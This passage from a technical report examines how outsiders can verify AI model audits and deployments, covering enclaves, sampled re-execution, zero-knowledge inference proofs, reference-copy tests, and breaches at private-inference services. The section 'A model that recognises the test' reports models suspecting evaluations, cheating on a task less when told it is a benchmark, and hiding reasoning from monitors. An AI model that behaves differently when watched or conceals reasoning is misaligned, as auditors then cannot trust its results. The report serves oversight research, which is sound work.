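| Require three makers to agree | 0.1% | 27% |
| Accept any one of three, chosen by the attacker | 27% | 27% |

Supporting chips from several makers doesn't by itself make a result more trustworthy, because an operator who can choose the chip can choose one it knows how to break. Requiring enclaves from three makers to agree on the result fixes this, but an attacker can still steal the weights or test questions by breaking any one of the three. Requiring agreement makes most sense when a faked score would do more harm than a leak, for example when the questions are already public and the model is old. For a developer's most valuable model, the extra risk of theft may be unacceptable.

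The calculation also assumes more independence than the hardware has. DDRop affected both Intel and AMD processors, and machines with either may use the same model of NVIDIA GPU. The 2024 trial and AVERI's evaluation used different makes of processor, but both used an NVIDIA H100, so a flaw in the GPU's protection could have affected either one.

Machines may also produce different results when nobody is cheating, because different chips can round numbers differently and models often choose words partly at random. Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, cites Verde, which gets identical results from several kinds of NVIDIA GPU by controlling the order and precision of the arithmetic. Without something similar, the parties would have to decide in advance how large a difference between scores to tolerate, and someone could cheat undetected by staying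 within that margin.

### Checking the work without trusting the same chip

In a working draft, also from MIRI, Cankaya proposes giving up on chips that both sides trust. Cankaya assumes the two sides are hostile countries, each working with its own companies. Arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that rivals could both trust, and according to Cankaya they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Sabotage during manufacture can be almost impossible to find, even with an electron microscope.

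In this design, each side trusts only its own processors. The checking works like this:

1. Simple devices called network taps record a hash of all the traffic between a group of AI servers and the outside. The verifier receives only the hashes.
2. The operator keeps the traffic, or a way to reproduce it, along with an index of what it contains.
3. The verifier later picks some hashes at random. The operator must supply the matching data to an isolated set of computers in its own building.
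4. Each side's computer confirms that the data matches the hashes, then runs the model again to see whether it produces the recorded output.
5. If the computers agree, a short verdict leaves the building. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the two sides investigate.

Both sides have to trust some parts, but these are simple enough to inspect. For example, an optical splitter made of fused glass fibres sends the same signal to both parties, so the operator sees everything the verifier's device sends out. This prevents the verifier from secretly exporting the weights and the operator from secretly changing the verdict.

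Random sampling means that the system does not have to catch every violation. If a fraction $f$ of the work breaks the rules and the verifier checks $n$ random pieces, the chance of catching at least one violation is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

If one piece in 1,000 breaks the rules, 3,000 checks give about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one violation, assuming a check always recognises one. Cankaya argues that such checks deter cheating if the chance of detection, multiplied by the loss from getting caught, exceeds the expected gain.

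The design does not rely on Intel, AMD or NVIDIA to vouch for their own chips, and Cankaya thinks it could use mostly off-the-shelf parts. But cameras, sensors or guards would have to watch the site continuously, and inspectors would have to check the cables and optical parts. A technical fault could look like cheating, and the verifier's computer could be programmed to leak one bit of information by causing a fault. The two sides would therefore need rules for investigating faults and a limit on how many to tolerate. Enclaves have a practical advantage because companies already sell them and have used them in audits, whereas Cankaya has only a draft design and asks experts to find its mistakes.

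The design would also need changes to suit an ordinary outside audit. The strictest version trusts only processors made in the verifier's own country, and an organisation like METR does not make processors. It could buy its own computers and accept some risk from their makers, but the developer would have to let those computers process its weights inside the building. The design hides the operator's data from the verifier but is not intended to hide an auditor's test questions from the developer. Keeping those questions secret would be harder, because the operator can watch the link that carries the verifier's requests.

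## Showing that the tested model is the deployed one

An audit tests one version of a model on certain dates. Even if the audit's hardware worked perfectly, the developer could later serve customers a different version. Google's pilot, for example, did not establish whether the tested and deployed models were the same.

A model's name does not show which version somebody tested. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking. A company with that many variants could as easily submit one to an auditor and sell another. Firms that resell access to other companies' models have also made false claims about them. *API-TAIL* (Mei, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies from 2026 that documented such claims and unclear routing between models.

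### How the two can differ

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a company could save money without its customers noticing. Most fit into the first three groups below.

- **Other weights.** The service runs a smaller or older model, perhaps only when it is busy.
- **A compressed version.** The service stores the weights with fewer bits, skips some layers, or uses fewer of the model's experts.
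- **Other instructions.** The developer changes the system prompt, the hidden text that it puts ahead of each user's question, or lowers the limit on how long the model may reason.
- **Other filters or tools.** The audit covers the model alone, and the product adds a safety filter or a web search, or the other way round.
- **An update after the audit.** The developer trains the model further and keeps the name.
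- **Different behaviour by the same model.** Everything matches, but the model acts differently because it suspects a test.

The tested model can differ from the deployed one for honest reasons. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Evaluators have good reason to do this, but the result then applies to a version that customers never use, and readers of the audit need to know that.

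### Attestation with every reply

In the Cambridge prototype, each reply to a user carries an attestation linking the reply to the hash of the audited weights. This detects a change in the weights, but the audited behaviour may also depend on the instructions given to the model.

The design for grant reviews by Bicakci covers more. For each proposal, the enclave signs a dated record that contains:

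- a hash of the document as the applicant submitted it, and another of the cleaned-up text that the model read
- measurements of the model, the scoring rules and the prompt template
- the model's output

The design needs two hashes of the proposal because software first removes hidden text, which could contain instructions to the model. If an applicant suspects that the agency removed something else, an appeals board can repeat this step and compare the result. Bicakci also cites a Microsoft service whose public attestation policy lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the system prompt.

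Attesting each reply adds little delay once the service runs in an enclave. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) reports that producing an attestation on Amazon's enclaves took about 98 milliseconds and checking it took 5 milliseconds. Moving the whole service into enclaves is a larger burden for the developer. The attestation doesn't cover a filter that runs on another server, and a hardware flaw could let an operator forge the entire attestation.

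### Rerunning a sample of the work

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system built for customers of cloud AI services. It covers both fine-tuning and ordinary replies, and it does not need an enclave big enough for the whole model.

1. The provider publishes a hash of the base model before it signs any contract with the customer.
2. It does the work on ordinary GPUs. Software divides the model's layers into blocks, saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next, and sends the customer their hashes.
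3. When the work is finished, the customer picks some blocks to check.
4. An enclave on the provider's side loads only those blocks, confirms that the saved numbers match the hashes, reruns the calculation and compares the results.

For fine-tuning, a block also covers a limited number of training steps, so one block might be four layers over eight steps. The weights never leave the provider.

It may seem odd to rely on hashes that the suspect computed. But each block's output is the next block's input, so the hashes form a chain that leads back to the published base model and the customer's own data. A provider that cheats has to break the chain somewhere, and it must commit to the hashes before it knows where the customer will look. If it has tampered with $k$ of $N$ blocks and the customer checks $n$ at random, the chance of catching it is

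$$1-\binom{N-k}{n}\Big/\binom{N}{n}.$$

With 1,000 blocks, 100 of them altered, checking only 10 gives about a 65 per cent chance. Jin, Zhang and colleagues calculated the odds for several kinds of cheating on Llama-3.1-8B, using blocks of four layers and eight steps:

| What the provider does | Share of blocks checked | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Skips half the training steps | 5% | 99.3% |
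| Replaces every layer at one training step | 20% | 87.3% |
| Alters a tenth of the weights | 50% | 50.0% |

Crude cheating to save money is easy to catch, but a small, deliberate change to the weights is much harder to catch. Smaller blocks improve the odds of detection but slow the work.

On two language models, recording made replies take 4 to 15 per cent longer and used up to about 4 megabytes of storage. Each check took 6 to 27 seconds. Recording slowed fine-tuning by 11 to 36 per cent, and the records for 2,048 training examples took up 131 to 304 gigabytes.

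Those figures may understate the slowdown. The enclave runs on a different processor from the GPU and rounds numbers differently, so the check has to tolerate small mismatches. With bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, the ordinary rounding errors were about as large as the changes an attacker would need to alter an answer. Jin, Zhang and colleagues therefore call for at least 32-bit numbers when checking replies. Their default setting was bfloat16, so the measured slowdown probably leaves out the extra time that 32-bit numbers would take.

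AFTUNE could be most useful when a developer updates a model after an audit. In the Cambridge design, a fine-tuned model needs a new audit. With AFTUNE, the developer could show that the new weights came from training the audited ones on stated data for a stated number of steps. That would help an auditor decide how much to retest, though it would not show that the new model still passes. AFTUNE also assumes that the customer supplies the training data, whereas a developer updating its own product would usually want to keep the data secret.

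### Proving the calculation

A zero-knowledge proof would remove the need for an enclave. The developer publishes a commitment, a short value that binds it to specific weights without revealing them. It then supplies a reply together with a proof that the committed model produces that reply from the user's request.

In April 2026 Bicakci still considered this out of reach for large language models. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, which Anthropic staff built with researchers from several universities and companies. It proves that replies came from Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with about 401 billion weights. The most detailed comparison of FlashProve with other systems is in *Sable* (2026), by Solberg, a competitor.

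| System | Size of model | Time | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | up to 13 billion weights | under 15 minutes for one run | 183 kB (7-billion model) | yes |
| Sable | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MiB | no |
| FlashProve | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | about 111 tokens a second | 18.8 MB | yes |
| FlashProve-Next | 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one proof | 8 MiB | intended, but part of the argument is unfinished |

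FlashProve reaches its speed on one NVIDIA H100 by handling 24 passages of 1,024 tokens together, so a batch takes

$$\frac{24 \times 1{,}024}{111} \approx 221\ \text{seconds}.$$

According to Song, proving takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary service needs to read the same text. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives a range of 70 to 95 times. A company is unlikely to spend that long on every reply, but it might for a few replies that an auditor picks.

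The proof also has limited coverage. According to Solberg, FlashProve by default checks only the token that the model rates most likely to follow the passage. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply by a looser standard. It does not check the random choice of words that most services use, and it accepts a reply that somebody has cut short as if it were complete.

Sable checks every token, the random choices and the point where the reply stops. Its proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as the calculation and cost about 6 cents for 4,096 tokens. But each proof reveals a little about the model, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would leak a closed model's weights. He proposes Sable for open models, and for verifiers such as auditors that can handle a large proof.

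Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that uses whole numbers, because floating-point results vary slightly with the hardware. For Sable's 32-billion-parameter model, the most likely next token matched the original's at 86.3 per cent of positions. FlashProve's version disagreed with the 16-bit model at 6.8 per cent of positions in one set of text and 9.4 per cent in another. If a company proved the whole-number version but served the ordinary one, the proof would not cover the model that customers use. Solberg's solution is to serve the whole-number version. For two newer models, that version scored within 1.7 points of the original on standard tests, which suggests that customers would lose little.

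Song tries to prove the calculation the service actually ran. FlashProve-Next records the service's ordinary floating-point work and proves that randomly chosen pieces are correct to within rounding error. Its commitment also covers the system prompt, the number formats and the rule for choosing words. A random number from the client stops the provider from reusing an old reply.

Sampling means that somebody has to decide how much cheating to tolerate. If a fraction $\sigma$ of the work is bad and the proof checks $k$ pieces, one attempt passes with probability $(1-\sigma)^k$. A provider could privately make many attempts, $Q$ in all, and publish only a successful one, so the chance of getting away with it is at most

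$$Q(1-\sigma)^k = 2^{64}\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{105} = 2^{-41}$$

for $\sigma = 0.5$ and 105 pieces. The proof needs that many from each of three groups. This makes it practically impossible to cheat on half the work, but a provider could skip just under half of it every time and always pass. Song argues that realistic ways of saving money, such as switching to a cheaper model, spoil much more than half. Lowering the limit to a tenth would make each proof about 6.6 times as expensive. The system also leaves out other models around the main one, such as a separate safety classifier.

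*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM needed 388 seconds for a proof on a 7-billion-parameter model, while its own scheme took milliseconds. The scheme reveals the calculations along one path through the network, and the proof has to include the weights on that path, which is a serious drawback for a proprietary model.

### Comparing answers with a reference copy

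An outsider can also test a service without any help from the company that runs it. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) sets this up as a statistical test. Let $P_{\text{spec}}(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the advertised model gives reply $y$ to prompt $x$, and $P_{\text{actual}}(y\mid x)$ the probability for the service. The tester collects replies and asks whether they are consistent with

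$$P_{\text{actual}}(y\mid x)=P_{\text{spec}}(y\mid x)\quad\text{for all } x.$$

The method in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) gets one reply from the service and many from a reference copy of the model, then ranks the service's reply among them. If the service runs the same model, every rank is equally likely.

In practice honest services differ too. They choose words more or less randomly, discourage repetition or add a default system prompt, usually without telling anybody. A test that treats all of this as cheating will raise false alarms. Mei and colleagues therefore look for individual replies that remain odd after allowing for a shift in all of them. They run each reply through the reference copy and calculate

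$$z=\frac{\sum_t (s_t-H_t)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2}}.$$

Here $s_t$ measures how unlikely token $t$ was under the copy, $H_t$ is the expected value of $s_t$ at that point, and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. The method adjusts the temperature so that the scores centre on zero for the whole batch, then counts the replies with $z$ above 3. The alarm level is set by running the same procedure on honest configurations of the model. For short replies from Qwen3.8-27B, the alarm goes off if more than 7 out of 200 replies have $z$ above 3.

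They tried this on 26 ordinary services and on simulated cheats that answered a tenth of requests with another model:

| Advertised model | Substitute | Caught with 200 queries | Caught with 400 | Worst false-alarm rate (200 queries) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, short replies | previous release | 33% | 62% | 3.5% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, long replies | previous release | 69% | 93% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-4-31B, short replies | cheaper relative | 89% | 100% | 0.3% |
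| Gemma-4-31B, long replies | cheaper relative | 100% | 100% | 6.9% |

An audit of 200 queries cost less than 16 cents in charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. Across all the substitutes tested, the detection rate was at least 69 per cent in 13 of 16 cases. The rank test detected no substitutes on short replies once it was adjusted to accept the same honest configurations.

Their method misses some substitutions most of the time. When the older Qwen model came from its developer's own platform, the test detected it in at most 7 per cent of audits of long replies, even when that model answered a quarter of the requests. Services with 4-bit weights nearly always passed when replies were short. When replies were long, every 4-bit Qwen service passed, but results for Gemma varied widely.

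The false-alarm rate also matters for regular monitoring. An honest company with the worst rate in the table, facing 12 independent audits a year, would have a

$$1-(1-0.069)^{12}\approx 58\%$$

chance of at least one false accusation. Most of the services had far lower rates, but a single alarm is better grounds for another test than for a penalty.

The biggest obstacle to using this method on a proprietary model is that it requires a reference copy, so it is mainly useful to customers who buy access to open models. Song makes the same objection to several related methods, which also require knowing the hidden prompt or the random numbers the service used.

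### Proof that a safety filter ran

A developer may advertise a guardrail, a filter that checks what an AI agent reads, writes or does, and then skip it to save time. With proof-of-guardrail, the developer puts an open-source guardrail in an enclave, inside a program that handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The enclave measures this program before loading the developer's private agent. Each reply comes with an attestation of the program and a hash of the request and reply.

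Jin, Duan and colleagues tested the check by altering the filter's code, the attestation and the reply, and it caught all 210 attempts. Running inside the enclave made each step take 25 to 38 per cent longer. The machine cost 18.5 times as much as the small one that would otherwise be enough, though that meant 19 cents an hour instead of 1 cent.

They warn developers not to advertise the result as proof of safety, because a filter can run exactly as promised and still miss unsafe content. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters they used, recognised only 54 per cent of the unsafe examples in their test. Because the filter is public, a dishonest developer can practise getting past it. A weakness in the surrounding program might also let the private agent avoid the filter altogether.

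In the prototype, the enclave sent all its requests for model output to outside services, so the attestation showed which service the program called but not which model answered. Even Llama Guard 3 ran on an outside service, and no one would have noticed if the provider had swapped it for a cheaper model.

### When the weights match and the instructions don't

Suppose an auditor tests a health chatbot whose system prompt includes the sentence "If someone asks about an overdose, tell them to call a doctor." A month later the developer deletes the sentence because customers find it annoying. The service runs in an enclave that receives the system prompt as ordinary data. A full record would look like this, with invented hashes:

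| Item | At the audit | In the service |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 4b7e | 4b7e |
| Enclave software | 90c3 | 90c3 |
| Safety filter | 7d04 | 7d04 |
| System prompt | a21f | e95c |

An attestation that covered only the weights and software would still match after the prompt changed. A record like Bicakci's would show the change in the last line, but the user would see only that the prompt had changed, not how.

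AFTUNE would not help much. The customer knows the question but not the hidden prompt, so the text the model read would not match the customer's input either before or after the deletion. A proof tied only to the weights would pass. Proof-of-guardrail would also pass, because it treats the system prompt as part of the developer's private agent and deliberately leaves it unmeasured. A proof from FlashProve-Next should fail against the old commitment, because that commitment includes the prompt.

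Comparing the service with a reference copy might reveal the deletion. Mei and colleagues' test flagged one service that added its own system prompt in 79 per cent of audits with short replies and 99 per cent with long ones. It flagged another, which also used 4-bit weights, in only 0.4 per cent of audits with short replies and 52.5 per cent with long ones. The deletion would probably be harder to detect than either service's changes, because it affects only answers about overdoses, and the test prompts were general conversation, code and mathematics.

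### A model that recognises the test

An enclave can hide the test questions from the developer but not from the model, which has to read them. AISI reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend. According to 凤凰网's account, models also sometimes behaved differently depending on whether somebody was monitoring them.

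Anthropic found signs that models often act differently when they consider that they might be in a test. Its investigators used interpretability tools to look for cases where Mythos 5.2 internally treated a situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. They found this in 43 per cent of the transcripts from an automated audit, compared with 36 per cent for the earlier Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company says little about whether the models behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot correct the audit's findings for this effect.

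In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in 7 per cent when one line was added at the start, "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated almost as often with the line as without it, in 53 per cent of runs compared with 57. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it used a single artificial task. But the weights were the same with and without the line, so every hash of them would have matched despite the change in behaviour.

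Reading the model's written reasoning may not reveal its suspicion. AISI found that, without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving particular things out of their reasoning when told to, though nobody has shown how often they do this unprompted. Pour Demain's design would give auditors a better chance of finding suspicion through further testing of the model, but none of the methods for matching a tested model to a deployed one includes such testing.

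| Difference | Attestation with each reply | AFTUNE | Zero-knowledge proof | Reference copy | Proof-of-guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other weights | yes | yes, if the sample includes an affected block | yes, for the tokens it checks | usually | no |
| Compressed version | yes | yes, if the sample includes an affected block | yes, for the tokens it checks | often missed at 4 bits | no |
| Other instructions | only if the record includes them | only if the customer knows the whole input | only if the commitment includes them | sometimes | no |
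| Other filters or tools | only if the enclave measures them | no | no | untested | yes, for the named filter |
| Update after the audit | yes | yes, and it can show how the developer made the update | yes | if the replies change enough | no |
| Different behaviour when the model suspects a test | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** | **no** |

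## What checks of attested services in operation have found

Audits in enclaves are still rare, but several companies already run AI models in enclaves for paying customers, a service they call private inference. As in an audit, the customer's software can check the attestation before it sends anything. Outsiders have begun to check these services, and their findings are the closest thing to field evidence on attestation in daily use.

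### Prompts with fake login keys in them

In 2026 the security company Dragos tested whether AI services kept prompts private. Over several months, it sent about two million prompts to widely used services, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). Each prompt contained a unique web address and fake login keys for an empty Amazon cloud account. If anybody used the keys, Dragos could work out which prompt they had read. At least three providers showed signs of a leak.

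OpenRouter passes customers' requests to many companies that run models. It removed three of these companies after the findings, as it announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026). It also stopped treating 125 access points to models as eligible for zero data retention, some of them only as a precaution. OpenRouter had not named the three companies by 1 December, but Miller writes in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (2026) that they appear to be AtlasCloud, GMICloud and Phala.

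Phala serves models only from enclaves, and its *Private Inference* page calls privacy "a property of the build, not a promise". According to Miller, the intruder first got into a system outside the enclave, then reached a server running in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. Miller thinks a properly used enclave would have stopped the attack. A software developer had reported similar problems at Phala before. OpenRouter had been sending Phala 40 to 75 billion tokens a day, most of Phala's traffic, and sent none after 11 November, so a provider can lose most of its traffic over this kind of mistake.

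Tests like this give outsiders some way to check a promise of zero data retention, but they reveal retained data only if someone tries to use the keys. They would not detect a developer copying an auditor's questions into its training data.

### Miller's stages

The researcher Andrew Miller runs a public dashboard, *Is private inference real yet?*, which requests attestations from providers every day and checks them automatically. Miller also gives each service a stage, which depends partly on things a program cannot check. These requirements decided most of the verdicts in May 2026:

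- The operator publicly records every change to the software.
- Outsiders can trace the measured hash to code that they can rebuild.
- Users get notice of an upgrade before it takes effect.
- The operator has no back door or debugging route into the enclave.

A service that fails them stays at Stage 0.

| Service | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| NEAR AI, used with a strict client | Stage 1 | public record of changes, and the client refuses new software until somebody has reviewed it |
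| Tinfoil | Stage 1 | nothing that the operator can still change affects the prompts |
| RedPill, for models on Phala's basic set-up | Stage 0 | a development version of the operating system leaves the operator a way to log in |
| RedPill, for models from Chutes | Stage 0 | the evidence leaves out the GPU and the software's configuration |
| Venice | Stage 0 to 1 for its infrastructure, Stage 0 for its instructions to AI agents | other companies run the models, and the instructions omit the standard checks |

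The verdict on NEAR AI's service depends on the customer's software (the client) as well as the company's own. In May, NEAR AI's gateway, the machine that receives and forwards requests, did not restrict which software the model servers ran, so the client had to. A customer using an ordinary client would have had less protection.

Miller also rated Phala's key management system at Stage 0, along with most gateways built on the same software. Their operators could change the software without leaving a log, and no third party had reviewed it. A service can therefore attest its model server properly and still depend on a key store that outsiders cannot check.

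The automatic checks covered 22 models, and only one passed everything required for its type of service. Half gave the program nothing to check, in some cases because the service timed out or no longer offered the model. The other 11 did well on the basics:

| Automatic check | Passed, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| The attestation is fresh, comes from a genuine Intel processor, and covers the enclave's key | 11 |
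| The GPU has a valid attestation too | 9 |
| The attestation covers the software's configuration | 7 |
| The model server behind the gateway has a valid attestation | 0 |

The program did not require the last check for every type of service, so one model could fail it and still pass overall. The chips produced the evidence they should, but there were gaps in connecting that evidence to everything else that handles a prompt.

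The automatic results also don't match the stages. The only model that passed belonged to Venice, not to either of the Stage 1 services. The dashboard uses software from Phala that reads verdicts from Intel's and NVIDIA's services without checking the signatures on them, so even a pass is weaker evidence than it seems.

One of the strict client's checks caught a substitution on 5 May, when a request for DeepSeek-V3.1 would otherwise have gone silently to a Qwen model. The check detected a mismatch in the model's name, so it would presumably have missed different weights under the right name.

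Miller wrote the dashboard, gave the verdicts and wrote the November article, so most of this evidence reflects one person's judgement. The dashboard had grown to about twenty providers by August, according to Bednar's *Hardware attestation for end-to-end encrypted AI inference* (2026). Bednar examined Venice separately and also found that attestation covered only parts of the service.

### What reviewers find in public records, and what they miss

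An auditor of one of these services can read its source code, compare the published hash with the attestation, and check public logs to see what ran on a given day. Miller describes the work as a search for gaps, places where the operator could change what code runs, or what that code can access, without the change appearing in the attestation.

Bednar found several weaknesses in Venice's attested service. A gateway in an enclave run by Phala decrypts each prompt and forwards it to other attested machines. The gateway assembled its code at start-up, so the attestation did not identify exactly what ran. Somebody might have been able to install a login key without the attestation showing it, and error logs could have exposed fragments of failed requests. If the check on the next machine failed, the service recorded the failure but did not stop. The attestation also did not cover the weights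 or the software serving the model. Bednar still thinks the attestation provides substantially more evidence than an ordinary promise not to keep logs.

teemoon, a company that makes an app for NEAR AI's service, came close to preventing the break-in there. It had reviewed dozens of versions of the service's software since July. In August it reported that some administrative functions required no password, and in September that only one other program shielded them from outside requests. But it missed the two flaws that an attacker combined in early November to run code on a server.

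Miller describes this as a case in which the enclave worked as intended, because the fault lay in the software inside it. That is true of the hardware, but NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the intruder could still have observed requests on the server, including those in confidential mode. The intruder also downloaded account details for about 100 users and took chat histories and other data from 18 AI agents that were running outside the enclaves.

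NEAR AI was one of the two services at Stage 1 in May. The stages mostly concern what an operator could secretly change, so a service can meet them while running published code that has a serious flaw.

In November the security researcher KTibow reported a longer-lasting flaw that let an insider at Venice, or somebody who broke into its servers, read the model's supposedly encrypted answers. Four volunteer reviews of the same code since March, including one by Miller and two by Bednar, had missed it. Miller knows of only one professional audit of the software behind these services, a 2025 review by zkSecurity of the framework that NEAR AI and Phala both use. To Miller's knowledge, none of the providers offered to pay people for reporting flaws in the software.

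### Apple's and Meta's private clouds

Apple's Private Cloud Compute handles requests that are too complex for the model on a phone or laptop. Apple publishes the software for its servers so that researchers can inspect it, and records each release in a transparency log. A user's device sends data only to a server whose attested software appears in the log. According to *Trustworthy privacy for AI*, the servers delete the data after each request, and the design is meant to prevent even Apple's employees from accessing user data.

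Apple also makes the chips and runs the service, so its users depend on one company for the hardware, the software and the attestation. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* adds that users of such clouds must also trust network operators and systems that monitor for abuse. An analysis described in Tech Policy Press' *Can bots read your encrypted messages?* concluded that enclaves cannot provide the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption, in which only the people in a conversation can read it. This objection applies to enclaves in general and does not identify a fault in Apple's servers.

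Meta's Private Processing lets WhatsApp users ask an AI model to summarise their messages. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) promises that not even Meta or WhatsApp can access those messages. The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed the system before its launch and found 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that an attacker might have got around the privacy guarantees. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes four in detail:

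| Weakness | What it could have allowed |
|---|---|
| The measurement left out some settings | an insider at Meta runs other code under a valid attestation |
| The measurement left out the host's description of its hardware | the host reads messages or keys |
| The user's app believed the firmware's own claim about its version | a machine with known flaws passes as up to date |
| The attestation contained nothing to show that it was new | somebody who broke into one enclave impersonates the service indefinitely |

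Even with its resources, Meta had left out a nonce, a basic part of attestation that prevents the last problem. Before launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems completely and four partly. It chose not to fix the other eight, which Trail of Bits rated as minor or informational, and published its reasons. Meta also began recording the identities of authorised machines in external logs, but outsiders still could not fully reproduce its software.

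Trail of Bits concluded that the problems came from how Meta built the system, not from the idea of using enclaves, and that other companies would probably make similar mistakes. *AI and Secure Messaging Don't Mix*, which summarises an article for the American Civil Liberties Union, is more pessimistic. It calls the foundations of confidential computing shaky, particularly against an adversary as powerful as Meta, and recommends running any AI for private chats on the user's own device, an option that an auditor of a proprietary model doesn't have. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, are also less concerned about AI that runs entirely on the device.

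### Plans at Cohere and OpenAI

In September 2026, Cohere added enclaves to Model Vault, a service that gives each customer a separate deployment of its models. Kerner (2026) reports in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* that Cohere plans to publish all the code that serves the models, so that independent auditors can check that it does not log, export or leak data. In Google's pilot with AVERI, by contrast, some of the code that handled the prompts was proprietary. Published code would help an auditor most if the build were also reproducible.

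A Cohere director told Kerner that every reply comes with an attestation report, but Kerner found it unclear whether the machine is verified for each request or only when it starts.

OpenAI has approached private inference through safety monitoring. In August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for risks visible only across several requests while keeping zero data retention (OpenAI, *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*, 2026). The customer controls the encrypted storage and receives the full alerts. OpenAI normally sees only an alert's category and severity, according to its *Our commitment to zero data retention*. This resembles the monitoring that *Auditor-in-a-Box* proposed.

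Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was itself testing private inference. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, who heads OpenAI's Private Stack team, lists incidents, appeals and software updates among the difficulties with such systems.

### How far this applies to a model audit

Hiding prompts from an operator is much like hiding test questions from a developer, so the findings about login routes, unmeasured settings and development modes apply directly to audits. The known limits of the hardware also apply, and reviewing the software cannot remove them.

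The services provide much less evidence about whether an enclave can protect weights from an auditor. Nearly all the models on Miller's dashboard are openly available, so an attacker had little reason to steal them. Ordinary customers also send only prompts, whereas an auditor may bring a program that runs beside the model or reads its internal signals. Tinfoil (2026) points out that even the size of the weights or serving code can be sensitive. A developer may therefore resist publishing the details that let outsiders check these services.

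Most of these services also do not prove which weights produced an answer. Venice's attestation did not cover the weights, and the client that caught the Qwen substitution compared only names. Statistical tests can provide some evidence of this for open models, but outsiders cannot run them on proprietary ones.

An audit enclave should be easier to defend than a private-inference service in one respect, because it can run for a few hours and accept connections from only two known organisations. A private-inference service accepts requests from strangers all day. But a public service also attracts repeated reviews, and the flaw in Venice's encryption remained after four of them. A program written for a single audit may get only one review before it receives the weights and the questions.
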